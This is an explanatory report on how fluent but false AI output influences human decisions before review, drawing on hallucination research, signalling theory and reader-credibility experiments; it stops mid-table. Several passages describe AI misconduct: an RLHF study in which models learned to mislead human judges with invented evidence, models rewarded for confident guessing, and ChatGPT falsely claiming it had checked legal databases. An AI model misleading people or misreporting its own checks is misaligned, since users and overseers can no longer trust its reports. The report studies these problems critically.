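# How fluent but false AI statements influence decisions before anyone checks them

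## What the concern is and the argument for it

AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write false statements in the same fluent, confident prose as true ones. Researchers, standards bodies and journalists worry that people act on these statements before anyone has checked them, and that checking later does not fully undo the effect. This worry rests on claims about how the models write and how people read.

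Suppose a grants officer at a foundation has a pile of applications, each with a one-page summary written by an AI model. One summary contains the sentence "A 2023 audit found weak controls over restricted funds." No such audit exists. Everything else on the page is accurate, and the false sentence reads like the rest. The officer decides that the applicant is a risk, writes a note recommending rejection and sends the file to a colleague for sign-off. The colleague reads the note and the summary, sees that they agree, and signs.

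Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, describes five real cases like this one, in which AI-generated text or citations got into official or quasi-official documents and the errors embarrassed governments. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), voluntary guidance from the US standards agency, gives a medical example in which a model summarises a patient's records wrongly, leading doctors to make the wrong diagnosis or recommend the wrong treatment.

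A language model learns from a large body of text to estimate which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It writes by repeatedly picking a continuation and adding it to the text. This procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true, although developers now often attach search tools, which can reduce errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces models' false statements to two stages of training. In the first, models learn patterns from text, but some facts follow no pattern they could learn. A person's birthday, for example, can't be worked out from other people's. In the second, developers tune and compare models on tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that says when it doesn't know. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told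 it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Such a falsehood is usually called a hallucination, meaning a false or invented statement that a language model produces as if it were fact. NIST prefers the term "confabulation". Unsupported statements are a wider category that includes anything a model presents as fact without adequate evidence, even if it happens to be true. If the applicant had failed an audit in 2023 but nothing in the file mentioned it, the sentence in the summary would have been true by luck and still unsupported.

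### Terms for the text and for the reader

Fluency is how smooth, grammatical and well organised a text is. Processing fluency is how easily a reader takes in a statement, whatever the cause. Repetition, for example, can make even a clumsy sentence easy to take in. Expressed confidence is how certain the wording sounds, regardless of how likely the statement is to be right. A well-written answer can be full of hedges, so a text can be fluent without sounding confident. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) treats fluency and expressed confidence as separate cues to credibility. "Polish" is a convenient word for the two together.

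Trust also differs from reliance. Trust is a reader's sense that a source will serve them well under uncertainty, while reliance is adopting an answer or acting on it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure both, point out that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. The grants officer could be in that position if she has one afternoon for the whole pile. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list saving time and reducing workload among the factors other than trust that lead people to rely on AI. A survey in which people report distrusting AI is therefore weak evidence of what they do with its answers.

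Overreliance means adopting a wrong AI answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Discernment is the difference between how far people accept true statements and how far they accept false ones. Suppose a model gives a reader 100 answers, and 80 are right.

| | Reader accepts | Reader rejects | Total | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 72 | 8 | 80 | 90% |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 8 | 20 | 60% |

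Overreliance is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Underreliance is 8 out of 80, or 10%. Discernment is 90% minus 60%, or 30 percentage points.

This reader judges 80 answers correctly (72 rightly accepted, 8 rightly rejected), the same score she would have got by accepting everything unread. She does have discernment, but it doesn't raise her score because she rejects as many right answers as wrong ones. Accepting everything gives a discernment of zero, as does rejecting everything. A warning that makes people ten points less willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, will therefore reduce overreliance without changing discernment.

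*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts overreliance differently. Participants give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and overreliance means that someone who was right switched to the AI's wrong answer. The grants officer had no view of the applicant until she read the summary, so this method could not count her as overreliant. The difference affects how far the research applies to cases like hers. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a multi-step procedure and only four presented the advice together with the task (some did both). Twenty tested novices. There is little research on professionals who read the AI's text before they see the evidence.

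### The argument in four premises

Different writers supply different parts of the argument. Put together, it runs as follows.

Premise 1: In AI text, polish does not track truth.

Premise 2: Readers take polish as a sign of truth.

Premise 3: Readers often settle on a view, or act, before they check.

Premise 4: Later review does not fully remove the effect.

Conclusion: Protection has to work at or before the moment of reading.

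Premise 1 implies only that a model's false statements are about as polished as its true ones, so polish doesn't help readers tell them apart. It doesn't imply that polished AI text is usually false. If 95 of a model's 100 statements are right, a polished one is 95% likely to be right, the same as the model's overall accuracy. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (2026) makes the related observation that models express memory, inference and speculation with the same surface fluency.

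In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that readers take polished prose as a sign of truth because it used to be one, though an imperfect one. Articulate prose once took education and editing, so it was some evidence of the writer's competence. Language models can now produce it with almost no effort, but readers still treat it as a signal. They call the result the Fluency Trap.

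A reader may accept a statement because the tool has usually been right, even if the prose doesn't sway them. This rival explanation of the same behaviour is easy to confuse with premise 2. Such trust is often sensible, but it means that better models won't automatically solve the problem. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raises the worry that people might stop fact-checking altogether once AI is accurate often enough. There would then be fewer errors, but each would be less likely to be checked.

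The remedy depends on why the officer believed the audit sentence. If premise 2 is false, and the officer believed it out of haste or because of the tool's track record, premises 3 and 4 still imply that the foundation would make a bad decision. But rewording the summaries to sound less certain would probably do little to prevent that, so the office would have to change how it organises its work.

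Premise 4 can hold for two reasons. A false statement can keep affecting someone's reasoning after they learn it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. The correction may also come too late to change the outcome, because the rejection letter has already gone out and the money has gone to another applicant.

The conclusion that later review "does not fully remove" the effect means that review is insufficient on its own, but it could still be useful. If a second look removed nine tenths of the effect, the foundation would be right to keep it and spend modestly on anything else. Much therefore depends on how large the effect is and how much of it review removes. NIST, which states the concern in similar terms, also concedes that the downstream scale and impact of confabulations are difficult to estimate.

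### What "before human review" can mean

Human review is a step in which a person is assigned to check AI output before it takes effect. People who say that a false statement has its influence "before human review" may mean any of three situations.

Sometimes there is no review. If the officer could reject applications on her own authority, the invented audit would go straight from the summary into a letter. Ibrahim and colleagues recount a similar failure in the US case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief containing six AI-generated citations to nonexistent cases, which they could have checked but did not. AI agents make this problem worse because they carry out chains of actions with little supervision, and Axios notes that it is becoming unclear what the "loop" in "human in the loop" refers to.

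In other offices a colleague does review the file, but only after the officer has made up her mind. A colleague who disagrees then has to overturn a recommendation, which is harder than making one.

The text may instead shape the reviewer's own judgement. The colleague starts from the same summary, and the officer's note seems to corroborate it, though the note has no other source. The audit sentence contributes by suggesting that an authority stands behind the claim without letting the reader inspect it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) calls such wording a verification signifier. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself, may also contribute. This situation is the hardest to detect from outside, since the foundation's records will show that two people approved the decision.

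Adding a reviewer is an obvious remedy where there was none. It does much less where the new reviewer reads the same page first.

### Error without intent to deceive

All of this can happen without anyone intending to mislead the officer. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, defines misinformation broadly, as content that contradicts the best available evidence, and counts AI hallucinations as a distinct form of it. Research on human misinformation explains falsehoods by what people believe, want or are trying to achieve, but hallucinations have no such explanation. Shao gives the example of Google's AI Overview, which in February 2025 cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The humorist was joking and Google did not intend to mislead, but users were still confidently told something false.

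The distinction affects how readers can defend themselves against false statements. Shao argues that fact-checking and reminders to think about accuracy often assume an intentional communicator. A reader who asks what the author stands to gain will catch some propaganda, but that question doesn't help with the audit sentence, because nobody gains from it.

People can also use models to persuade deliberately. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) warned participants both that models "sometimes make honest mistakes" and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested a model that had been given such a prompt. Even when the model was also required to use accurate information, it could mislead by selecting true facts and leaving out context.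 A text can therefore deceive without containing any unsupported statements, a case the four premises do not cover.

They also don't depend on how a deeper dispute about what language models are is settled. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that models form no beliefs, and that readers lose something even when the answer is correct, because they feel that they know it without having done the work of judgement. They call this condition Epistemia. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) replies that this is "a sound warning built on the wrong comparison", referring to the stage-by-stage comparison of human judgement with text generation. Whichever side one takes, one can still ask whether the grants officer would have believed the sentence about the audit.

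### Which premises are in dispute

Premise 1 is the least disputed. It is still unclear how weak a sign of accuracy polished writing is, and whether a model's hedges give some indication of it.

Premise 2 is contested. Shao takes the problem seriously but calls the persuasiveness of hallucinations speculative and in need of empirical testing. People also sometimes distrust AI too much. Zhang and colleagues describe readers marking down accurate text once they learn that an AI wrote it, and NIST warns that experts may be needlessly averse to these systems. An account on which people are simply too credulous about AI also has to explain this distrust.

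The dispute over premise 3 is mostly about the word "often". Whether people check presumably depends on the stakes, the time they have and how much work checking takes, so a figure from one setting may not apply to another. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, found that underreliance was the more common error, which fits poorly with premises 2 and 3.

Premise 4 rests on the continued influence effect, which is a finding about corrections in general. The effect may or may not hold for a sentence in an AI summary read by someone whose job is to check it. *When Hallucinations Travel* addresses part of that question, using a choice between medications to test how AI-generated false claims enter people's reasoning and become hard to separate from their source.

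## Why polished wording is weak evidence of truth in AI text

Polished wording does not track truth in AI text, though it used to, slightly, in human text. The theory of costly signalling, which the economist Michael Spence applied to job markets in 1973, explains the human case. A visible trait is evidence of a hidden quality when people who lack the quality find the trait harder to produce. Anyone could in principle write a careful ten-page report, but someone who knows the subject will more often find it worth the effort.

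Zhang and colleagues describe AI's effect on writing as a shift from a separating equilibrium to a pooling equilibrium. In a separating equilibrium, competent and incompetent writers produce different text, so a reader can tell them apart. When AI makes polish almost effortless, everyone produces it, and expert testimony and fabrication can look the same.

Readers could treat polished wording as evidence for a statement only because a writer who took care over the sentences had probably taken some care over the facts.

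### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that 90% of the statements a reader meets are true, whoever writes them. Human writers polish 80% of their true statements and 40% of their false ones, while an AI model polishes 99% of both. Out of 1,000 statements from each source, the reader sees:

| | Polished | Clumsy |
|---|---|---|
| Human, true | 720 | 180 |
| Human, false | 40 | 60 |
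| **Share true, human** | **95%** | **75%** |
| AI, true | 891 | 9 |
| AI, false | 99 | 1 |
| **Share true, AI** | **90%** | **90%** |

Bayes' rule gives the same answer more quickly. Before the reader considers style, the odds that a statement is true are 9 to 1. Polish multiplies those odds by the rate of polish among true statements divided by the rate among false ones. For human text that is 80/40, or 2, so the odds become 18 to 1, which is about 95%. For AI text it is 99/99, or 1, so the odds stay at 9 to 1. Because only the ratio matters, the odds would also stay the same if a model polished 60% of its true statements and 60% of its false ones.

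The table shows that readers of AI text mainly lose clumsy wording as a warning sign. In human text, polish raised the reader's confidence by five points, but clumsiness lowered it by fifteen. An editor who sent every clumsy human statement to a fact-checker would have caught 60 of the 100 false ones, but would also have sent 180 true ones. With AI text, the same rule catches one false statement. A reader who trusts polished AI text as much as polished human text will expect about one in 19 polished statements to be false, but one in ten is.

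### The same loss in a job market

Tailored writing lost its value as evidence on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) scored how closely each proposal for a coding job was tailored to the job post. Before language models were widely used, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored helped a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring predicted effort, and effort predicted whether the freelancer would complete the job, so employers had good reason to pay for it. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired freelancer would finish the job.

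Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written applications carry no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site around April 2023, when it gave some freelancers a tool that writes cover letters. The correlation between a tailored letter and an employer's reply fell by 52%. It also fell for letters that freelancers wrote without the tool, since employers couldn't see who had used it. Employers turned instead to freelancers' records on the site, and the correlation between reputation scores and replies rose by 22%.

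These studies measure workers' ability, so they support the mechanism but give no figure for the truth of statements. They are also evidence against the idea that readers keep trusting polish out of habit, since the decline appeared within a month of the tool's release and was larger among employers who had hired recently. But employers on Freelancer.com eventually find out whether the job got done. The grants officer who rejects an applicant over an invented audit may never learn she was wrong, so she has much less chance to unlearn the habit.

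### How training separates style from fact

Cheap polish would matter less if models wrote well only when they were right. Three features of their training work against that.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling from patterns in that text, but not birthdays, so it rarely writes anything like "Greatings. How kan eye help?", an example from Kalai and colleagues. It can presumably learn grammar, tone and the layout of a professional summary in much the same way as spelling. Nearly every document gives it practice in these, so its prose stays fluent even when it doesn't know the facts.

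Their proof starts from an easier task than writing, which is sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. A language model can do the sorting if one labels a statement valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the model rarely wrote errors, this sorter would rarely make mistakes. So where sorting is bound to fail, writing must fail too:

error rate in writing ≳ 2 × error rate in sorting

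The full version of the bound subtracts two correction terms. One is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, and the other is small when the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often it is right. If someone never appears in the training text, a sorter given an equal mix of right and wrong birthdays for that person can't do much better than a coin toss. Its error rate is about one half, so the lower bound on the error rate of written answers is close to 100%. This makes sense because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one.

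A related result concerns facts that appear exactly once in the training text. An argument that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of such facts to estimate how much is missing from the text entirely. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Despite the bound, a model can avoid false statements by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. The two results seem to conflict, but Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, which would presumably include "I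 don't know."

A language model has some information about how likely its answers are to be correct. After GPT-4's first stage of training, the probabilities it gave to answers on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those answers were right, though the match was weaker after later training. But a model can write an answer it gives a 90% probability and one it gives 30% in equally polished prose, whether or not it uses words like "probably" to mark the difference.

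The second cause is grading that rewards guesses. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Such grading also favours precision. A model asked for a date can score by guessing "September 30", but not by answering "sometime in autumn". This probably makes false statements more convincing, because a precise claim looks like one that somebody has looked up. For example, a mention of "a 2023 audit" is more persuasive than a mention of "some concerns in the past".

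"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how sure it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. With a threshold of 90%, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right would lose six points on average.

Kalai and colleagues showed how much abstaining matters by comparing two 2025 OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined to answer the rest. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, states that the problem persists in state-of-the-art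 models.

The third cause is human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to write answers that it scores highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns to score answers the same way. Confident wording can then raise an answer's score whether or not the answer is correct.

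Kalai and colleagues note that RLHF has reduced some kinds of falsehood, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, so its effect on accuracy isn't simply bad. Premise 1 depends only on the weaker claim that ratings reward polish in both right and wrong answers.

### A disputed experiment on human ratings

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes false answers harder for people to catch. They used small models from 2023, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but people still repeat its result.

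Wen and colleagues compared models' answers before and after RLHF, without telling the human judges which were which. In the main task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five experienced readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which option was right, with the passage in front of them. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run tests on it.

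| How often judges approved wrong answers | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model built on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF removed much of the clumsiness that used to give the models' false statements away. Before RLHF, a model might invent evidence that had nothing to do with its answer, or start by defending option A and end up defending option B. Afterwards, the invented evidence included plausible statistics, and the arguments held together. The models barely got better at the tasks themselves, and the judges didn't get lazier. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

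In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the original study's code. The training program had cut the passages so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer from what remained. The reward model was never given the passages, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right, whether or not they were correct.

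They then repeated the training for one of the three settings, using a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign of the model gaining reward at the expense of truth. When they trained the newer model with the cut passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, but they still saw no such sign. The original result is therefore fragile, and the cuts may not fully explain it. They did not repeat the part with human judges. The original paper's first author replied that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole passage either.

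Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They object to using this experiment as evidence of how often ordinary training has that effect, and that objection seems right. The experiment is better evidence of what happens when whoever gives the reward can't check the answer. That condition is realistic, since Wen and colleagues note that developers often get feedback from anonymous, untrained people who spend about a minute on each judgement.

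### When one model rewrites another

A statement may also pass through several models before a person reads it. The foundation might use one tool to pull facts out of an application and another to turn them into the one-page summary. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested how a text changes when it is passed along this way. They gave the text to Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model, and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They then gave the output to a fresh copy of the model, and repeated this until the text had gone through 100 times.

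One test used ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, with the same factual content but wording that ranged from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the texts initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 passes, all scored close to 4.4. The most hedged texts had gained 1.7 points on average, and the most assertive had lost about 2.3. A reader of the final versions could learn almost nothing from the wording about how sure the first author had been.

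In another test, on a news story about library renovations, hedges were among the first details lost. Half were gone after one pass, while the city's name remained every time.

Ghafouri and Ferrara then showed people either the original texts or the relayed ones. On a seven-point scale, average credibility rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for hedged texts and from 3.42 to 4.31 for assertive ones. Added certainty can't explain both gains, because relaying had made the assertive texts less assertive. Readers may have liked the smooth, moderate tone.

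Readers' intentions changed less consistently. People who read the relayed versions were no more willing to use sweeteners. For the hedged text, willingness fell from 2.93 to 2.53, a change that could be due to chance. But willingness to share the text rose from 3.19 to 4.20 for the hedged version and from 3.10 to 3.65 for the assertive one. So the wording affected what people thought of the text more than what they intended to do about its subject. More sharing can still spread false statements to new readers.

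This was one model following one instruction, and few offices would pass a text along 100 times. But most of the details lost from the news story were gone within the first 20 passes. Readers also noticed the loss. They rated the shortened story, which had gone from 195 words to about 50, less informative than the original.

### Other ways of judging a source

If style doesn't help, readers might fall back on other methods. In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher P.D. Magnus considers five methods people use to judge unfamiliar sources and argues that chatbots undermine all of them to some degree.

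Magnus explains why style used to be useful evidence by distinguishing between talking like a physicist and doing physics. People who learn to talk like physicists usually pick up some physics on the way. A language model can learn to talk that way from text alone, so the usual correlation between sounding like a physicist and being able to do physics breaks down.

Another method is to trust an established authority. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be one, because it models what people write and has no independent model of the world. This is the most contestable part of the paper. He discusses an experiment in which a language model trained only on records of Othello games developed an internal representation of the board. He replies that in a chatbot, any such representation would be part of a model of discourse about everything else, which could interfere with it.

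A reader can also reject absurd claims by asking whether the content is plausible. For example, ChatGPT once told Magnus that the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which can't be right because the name includes Rudner and Douglas, not Popper and Lewis. But this check doesn't help with the audit sentence, because charities do sometimes fail audits.

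Testing a source on something the reader already knows is more promising, but it is less reliable for ChatGPT than for a human expert. It works fairly well for an expert because it would be a coincidence if the expert's knowledge ended exactly where the reader's does. ChatGPT, however, could give a good account of inductive risk, a well-known topic in the philosophy of science, and then go badly wrong on the closely related James-Rudner-Douglas thesis.

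The last method is to consult several sources, but asking a second chatbot, or the same one twice, adds little. One of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real. It replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not access.

Magnus's examples come from ChatGPT 3.5, and search tools have since weakened the last point. A chatbot can now link to a real audit report, but the reader relies on the report, rather than the chatbot's wording, only if she opens it.

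### Fluent people and accurate models

Polish was only a modest signal even before language models, when readers already coped with good writing from both experts and frauds. Galdin and Silbert estimated that tailored proposals, even when they were informative, had a correlation of 0.55 with a freelancer's ability. Readers could probably never learn much from differences in polish within a single author's work, because a good columnist writes her mistakes as well as everything else and a skilled fraud polishes every lie. Style did help readers choose between authors. The grants officer can't use it that way when one AI tool writes every summary she receives, because she is reading only one author.

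Zhang and colleagues found no sign that readers could tell false AI text from accurate AI text by the wording alone. In their study of 81 people, participants who had only the text to judge by gave fluent fabrications an average rating of 6.28 and accurate summaries 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. False statements may still read slightly differently from true ones in ways these readers didn't detect.

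The better objection, which is correct, is that models have become more accurate, so AI text as a whole deserves more belief than it used to. If 98% of a model's statements are true, so are 98% of its polished ones, compared with 95% for polished human text in the worked example. A reader could reasonably trust the model more than the average human writer, but how well a particular sentence reads still wouldn't help them judge whether it is true.

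How accurate models are depends heavily on the question and on how readily they decline to answer. The technology website Live in the Future lists results from about May 2026 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 50% and Claude Opus 4.7 36%. These rates look alarming partly because they exclude the questions a model answered correctly. They are the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly instead of declining. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of all questions correctly, so it was wrong on about 37% and declined about 6%.

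Newer models have since come out, and a test of recall is harder than summarising a file the model has been given. The figures are still a useful warning against treating "AI" as one source with one error rate. Magnus makes a similar point about chatbots in general, whose reliability varies with the product, version, topic and even the phrasing of the question.

Suppose 98% of the statements the foundation's tool makes are true, and the officer has summaries of 30 applications, with 20 statements in each summary. She would be right to believe almost any statement she picked at random, but about 12 of the 600 would be false. If the false statements fell at random, about ten of the 30 summaries would contain at least one, and she could not find the errors by looking for bad writing.

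## Whether fluent wording makes false statements more believable

The grants officer can't find false sentences by looking for bad writing, but it doesn't follow that good writing makes her believe them. She might have believed the audit sentence just as readily if it had been clumsily written. Premise 2 needs evidence that people are more likely to believe a text that is easier to read, even when its author, its claims and how certain it sounds stay the same.

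### Repeated statements and easy print

The oldest evidence comes from experiments with trivia. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) gave college students 60 plausible statements on each of three occasions, two weeks apart. The students, who were unlikely to know whether the statements were true, rated how true each seemed from 1 to 7. Twenty statements appeared every time, and the other forty were new on each occasion. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, for false statements as well as true ones, while ratings of the new statements stayed about level. Psychologists call this effect of repetition the illusory truth effect.

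*The Truth About the Truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) pooled 51 studies of whether repeating a statement makes it more believable. People rated statements about 0.4 standard deviations truer on the second reading than on the first, and rated repeated statements about 0.5 standard deviations truer than new ones read at the same sitting. Researchers usually describe effects of this size as small to medium. In Hasher's experiment, the difference was half a point on a seven-point scale, enough to change a close judgement but not to make people believe something they thought absurd.

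Repetition is usually thought to make statements more believable by making them easier to take in, so other things that make them easier to take in should have the same effect. Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested this in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* by showing people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, in colours that were either easy or hard to read. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones somewhat more often.

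McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) came closer to testing prose style than work on colour did, by changing the wording of sayings while keeping their meaning. People judged the rhyming "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" a more accurate description of human behaviour than "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". The advantage of rhyme shrank when the researchers told people to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its content.

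These effects are real, but they may not carry over to AI text, partly because they seem to depend on contrast. In *Mix Me a List* (2009), Dechêne and colleagues found that repetition raised belief when people saw repeated and new statements mixed, but not when a list held only one kind. An officer who reads 30 equally polished summaries has no clumsy ones in the pile to compare them with.

At least one famous result from research on print has failed to hold up. In a 2007 experiment by Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues, students solved more trick maths problems when the font was faint and hard to read, which suggested that such fonts make people think more carefully. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect. The 2007 claim was about careful thinking rather than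 belief, so its failure doesn't directly undermine Reber and Schwarz, but it does weaken the idea that ugly AI text would make readers more wary.

### Why ease can feel like truth

Readers notice when a statement is easy to take in, but they usually don't know why. Often it is easy because they have seen the claim before or know things that fit with it, and then the ease is some evidence that the claim is true. But dark ink makes a statement feel easy in much the same way. Someone who reads "Osorno is in Chile" in dark ink may mistake that ease for a vague memory of seeing the city on a map.

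Going by familiarity is a sensible rule under certain conditions, because there is usually one right answer to a question and many wrong ones. Suppose a reader wants to know which of ten towns a factory is in. Each of her sources is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes fall evenly on the nine wrong towns. If one source names Leeds, the chance that it is Leeds is 70%. If a second source, working independently, also names Leeds, there are two ways this could have happened:

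both right: 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

both wrong, with the same wrong town: 0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 9 = 0.01

The chance that it is Leeds is now 0.49 out of 0.50, or 98%. A reader who has forgotten both sources and only feels that "Leeds" sounds familiar would still do well to trust that feeling. Reber and Unkelbach (2010) defend the rule more generally in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, arguing that ease is a justified basis for belief as long as most of the statements a person meets are true.

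This depends on the sources being independent. If the second source copied the first, the chance is still 70%, but "Leeds" feels just as familiar as it would from two independent sources. The officer's colleague has the same problem when he reads about the audit in the summary and again in her note. Asking a model the same question several times is different, because a model that is guessing may give a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. The reader then has a reason for doubt that a single answer would not give.

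People seem to learn the link between ease and truth, and can unlearn it. In *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007), Unkelbach gave people practice with feedback in which the statements that were easy to process were mostly false. Afterwards they were more likely to call easy statements false. This fits what happened on Freelancer.com, but both findings have limited application to the officer, who gets little feedback.

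Readers can also discount how easy a text is to read when the reason is obvious. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, found that needlessly long words made readers think an author less intelligent. But when readers could see that low printer toner had made a page hard to read, they overcorrected and judged the author more favourably. Chatbot users know that chatbots write smoothly about everything, so in principle they could disregard that smoothness when judging whether a claim is true. Experiments with chatbots could test whether they do.

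### A fluent chatbot that makes mistakes

The most direct of these is a 2026 experiment at Radboud University in the Netherlands, *Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination*. Participants read a conversation with a chatbot about *The Lord of the Rings*. The conversation had four versions, with fluent or non-fluent language and with or without errors. All participants had passed a quiz on the subject, so they could have noticed the errors. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information just as highly as a curt system that gave correct answers. In its headline, the university presents this as a finding about credibility.

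It would be easy to conclude from this that readers of fluent text don't notice errors, but the result, if anything, points the other way. The two versions that came out equal differ in both fluency and accuracy. Two quite different patterns would make them equal, as these invented ratings on a seven-point scale show:

| | Curt, correct | Eloquent, with errors | Eloquent, correct | Curt, with errors |
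|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency and errors both matter | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Neither matters | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The university's own interpretation, that fluent language made the faulty chatbot as credible as the flawless one, corresponds to the first row, where errors lowered the chatbot's rating by a point and eloquence raised it by a point. On this interpretation, readers noticed the errors and marked the chatbot down for them, because otherwise they would have rated the eloquent chatbot higher than the curt one.

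That result is still worrying, though it concerns the chatbot rather than any particular claim. A fan who knows that Frodo carried the Ring out of the Shire won't believe a chatbot's statement that Sam did, but she may still think the chatbot knowledgeable overall. The harm would come later, if that good opinion led her to trust its answer to a question she couldn't answer herself. The officer is already in that position because she has no independent knowledge of the applicant's audits.

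"Eloquent" and "curt" answers may also differ in more than fluency. A curt answer is usually shorter, less friendly and perhaps less helpful, and any of these differences could lower its rating. A cleaner test of premise 2 would show some readers a false claim in smooth prose and others the same claim in awkward prose, with the same length and degree of certainty, and then ask them whether the claim is true.

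*Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (Hedrih, 2025) reports a similar pattern with medical answers. People in the study couldn't tell doctors' answers from a language model's. They rated the model's highly accurate answers best, and its less accurate answers about the same as the doctors'. Readers again distinguished somewhat between better and worse answers, but something about the AI text made up for the errors. It could have been fluency, but a model's answers may also be longer, more thorough or kinder than a busy doctor's.

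### Friendly chatbots

*Chat but Verify*, a larger experiment by Liao and Sundar on how chatbots talk, measured the credibility of false information. The 477 participants believed they were trying out a new AI health assistant, but the conversation was scripted and contained false claims. The Russian newspaper Век gives the fullest description of the set-up in *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026). Half the conditions used a conversational version of the assistant, which greeted people, made small talk, remembered details from earlier in the chat and displayed its answers letter by letter, as if typing. The other version had none of these features. The false claims stayed on the screen for about eight seconds.

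McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people who talked to the conversational version found the information more credible. One of the claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. A higher rating doesn't mean that people believed the claim. If the average rose from 2 to 2.5 on a seven-point scale, for example, the claim would count as more credible, but most people would still think it false.

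The experiment also varied whether people could check the information. Liao and Sundar assigned participants to one of four conditions:

| Condition | What participants met | Result |
|---|---|---|
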